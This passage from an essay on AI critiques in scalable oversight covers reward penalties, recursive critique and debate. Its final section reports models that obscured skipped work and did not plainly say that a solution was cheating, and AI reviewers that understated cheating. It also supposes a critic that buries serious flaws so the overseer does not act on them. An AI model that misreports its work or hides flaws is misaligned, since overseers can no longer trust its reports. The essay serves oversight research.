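A better option is to subtract a fixed penalty for each remark. With a penalty of 0.25, a remark raises the critic's expected reward only if p² is above 0.25, which means the remark is more likely than not to be right. The developer would also have to weight each remark by how much the flaw matters, because a reward for calibration is the same whether the flaw is a security hole or a typo.

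### Which defects in a critique do the most harm

In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the properties of critiques one at a time. They had experts criticize AI-written descriptions of videos, then trained a model on the critiques. For comparison, they used an AI model to damage the critiques in three ways. They made some inaccurate by changing "the man is wearing black, not white" to "blue, not white", some incomplete by removing a needed correction, and some unhelpful by removing the fix and leaving only "the man is not wearing white".

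After each kind of training, they tested how often the model could tell the better of two descriptions, where guessing would give 50%:

| Training critiques | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Undamaged | 89.8% |
| No fix suggested | 67.2% |
| Incomplete | 56.6% |
| Inaccurate | 47.1% |

Inaccuracy did the most damage, which suggests that false alarms in training data are worse than missed flaws, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the inaccurate set had more damaged critiques. Critiques of descriptions that were already correct gained an invented error in the inaccurate set but stayed unchanged in the incomplete set.

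None of the three changes added padding, the kind of noise at issue here. A fourth version could have kept every correction and added three true but trivial ones. If a model trained on those critiques did as well as one trained on the originals, padding would matter much less in training data than in critiques written for people.

### Does a length penalty remove noise?

The obvious way to reduce padding is to penalize length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this with a small chat model, subtracting a fixed number of points from the reward for every 100 tokens (pieces of words). Answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

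Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. If a reward model favors both length and confidence, penalizing length can lead training to increase confidence further. They reviewed 30 published methods for correcting such biases and concluded that none had enough reported evidence to rule this out. They recommend checking how the trained model's length, confidence and flattery have changed, because tests of the reward model alone can't reveal the substitution. In this case there may also be a simpler explanation, that short answers leave less room for reasoning and for admitting doubt.

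The experiment didn't involve a critic, but simple arithmetic shows what could happen to one. Suppose a critic can make three remarks, each of which adds something to its reward:

| Remark | Words | Added reward | After a charge of 0.15 per ten words | After a charge of 0.22 per ten words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaw, with a failing input | 50 | 1.0 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| Nitpick | 8 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
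| Generic remark | 10 | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.12 |

The lower length penalty removes only the generic remark. The higher one also removes the mention of the serious flaw but leaves the nitpick, because the nitpick adds more reward per word. The critic could instead keep the serious flaw and cut the failing input, which the overseer needs to check the flaw quickly. A length penalty therefore removes whatever adds the least reward per word, and that is noise only if the reward already scores remarks correctly.

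A penalty per remark would work better here. At 0.3 each, the nitpick and the generic remark would both lower the critic's total score, but the critic could still give its evidence for the serious flaw. A critic could get around this penalty by packing several points into one remark, so the scorer would have to count separate claims.

A length limit may still be necessary when the judge favors long text, as in the Google DeepMind experiment where critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every time. But a developer who adds a limit should check what share of serious flaws the critic catches before and after, as well as the average length.

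### Critiques of critiques

DeepSeek's meta-verifier is a simple case of recursive critique, which means critiquing a critique instead of the original work. The hope is that each level is easier than the one before, just as checking a reported flaw is usually easier than finding it.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested recursive critique with 32 university graduates and sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. At the first level, a person read two other people's answers with their reasoning, criticized them and chose an answer. At the next level, another person read two of these critiques as well as the answers, and so on. Accuracy on a set of high-school math questions rose from 66% for people answering alone to 83%, 91% and 94% at successive levels. The higher levels mostly took no longer, although people had more to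 read.

But each level also draws on more people's work, so Wen and colleagues compared critiques of critiques with majority votes that took about the same total effort. The remaining advantage was small, at four percentage points on the math questions (between two and three questions) and less than two points on the other four sets. On one of those four, the majority vote did equally well.

The results are less encouraging when the work and the lower-level critiques come from AI, which is the case that matters for oversight. In four combinations of model and subject, people who read AI critiques did better than people answering alone. Adding a third level lowered their accuracy in three of the four, by between 1.6 and 4.7 points. Each set had only 64 questions, so those drops may be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that each level makes the task easier.

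AI models gained little when they criticized critiques themselves, probably because they seldom recovered from a shared mistake. When Qwen2.5-14B reviewed two wrong answers, it reached the right answer only 1.1% of the time. These are older models, but the limitation is partly inherent in the method. A second critic that only checks the first one's remarks can remove false alarms but can't find a flaw the first one didn't mention.

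Recursive critique is therefore better at improving precision than recall. DeepSeek's system for labeling new proofs compensates for the weaker recall by generating many independent critiques, each of which may find a different flaw. It then generates further critiques to check each reported flaw, and counts the flaw only if most of them confirm it. DeepSeek used only these labels in its last two rounds of training, and reports that in spot checks they agreed well with its mathematicians' judgments.

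### Could a critic learn to bury a flaw?

So far, the verbosity and hedging have been accidents of training. It would be more worrying if a critic deliberately reported a serious flaw in a way that kept the overseer from acting on it. The critic could then claim to have been honest, because the critique mentions the flaw.

Something like this already happens, at least in effect. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks. The models often mentioned unfinished work in a limitations section without making clear that they had simply skipped it. In one case, the researcher asked a model to merge several solutions, one of which was cheating, and describe how they differed. The model included enough information in its summary for a careful reader to work out that one solution was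 cheating, but never said so. It immediately confirmed the cheating when asked.

AI reviewers had similar problems. When the researcher asked them to review work critically, they usually reported cheating, but they often understated how bad it was and overstated how much the work had achieved. They did better when told to look for a specific kind of cheating.

These observations come from one researcher, who ran no controlled experiment and says that unusually hard tasks probably made the problems more common. He thinks the models behaved this way because training rewarded work that looked successful, particularly where success was hard to check, and he doesn't think they were deliberately sabotaging the work. The reviewers made mistakes partly because they believed misleading reports from the models that had done the work. He estimated a chance of about 70% that such behavior would be greatly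 reduced on comparable tasks within a year.

No study discussed here has found a critic that understood a flaw was serious and chose to hide it among minor remarks. Training might produce one if the critic's reward depended on whether the overseer approved the work. The critic would then get the most reward by mentioning every flaw, so as to pass any later audit, without alarming the overseer.

Developers can reward a model for admitting its errors, as DeepSeek did with its proof-writing model. The model writes a proof and then critiques it. The proof's score counts for 76% of the reward and the critique's score for 24%. A model that writes a worthless proof and admits the fatal flaw earns 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect earns nothing. Before this training, the model tended to declare its proofs correct even when a separate critic could easily find errors. However, the reward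 doesn't depend on how prominently the model reports the flaw.

Even an honest critic might be unable to expose some flaws. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, which arose in research on debate between AI systems. Suppose an AI supports a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps. At least one step must be wrong, but every step looks plausible, and nobody can tell which, perhaps not even the AI that wrote it. An honest critic can say only that the argument has a mistake somewhere. It could raise the same objection to a sound argument of the same length, so the overseer can't act on the objection.

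If no remark in a critique identifies a flaw, shortening the critique or ranking its remarks better will not help the overseer find it. Those changes can help when the critic has identified the flaw but buried it in a long critique, where the overseer could find it with enough time.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Georgios Piliouras and Geoffrey Irving proposed prover-estimator debate as a reply. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true, not find the mistake. To challenge an estimate, the prover has to pick that claim and defend it, and the process repeats on a smaller scale.

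Suppose the estimator gives each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The overseer has a reason to doubt the conclusion even though no single step looks doubtful. To restore confidence, the prover has to show that particular steps deserve a higher estimate, which it can't reliably do if it doesn't know where the mistake is.

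The main weakness, shown by the same example, is that the conclusion depends on telling a 99% chance per step from a 99.9% chance. At 99.9%, the chance that all 100 steps hold rises to about 90%. The theoretical guarantee therefore holds only for arguments that don't depend on such small differences, which might exclude many sound ones. The evidence on calibration also gives little reason to expect such precision from current models.

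Burying would be easier to test for than obfuscation because the test doesn't require knowing a critic's intentions. Researchers could insert the same serious flaws into work the critic believes is its own and work it believes is someone else's, then compare where each flaw appears in the critique and how severely the critic rates it. If the flaws consistently appeared later or got milder ratings when the critic believed the work was its own, overseers would have reason to use a different model as the critic, whatever the cause.
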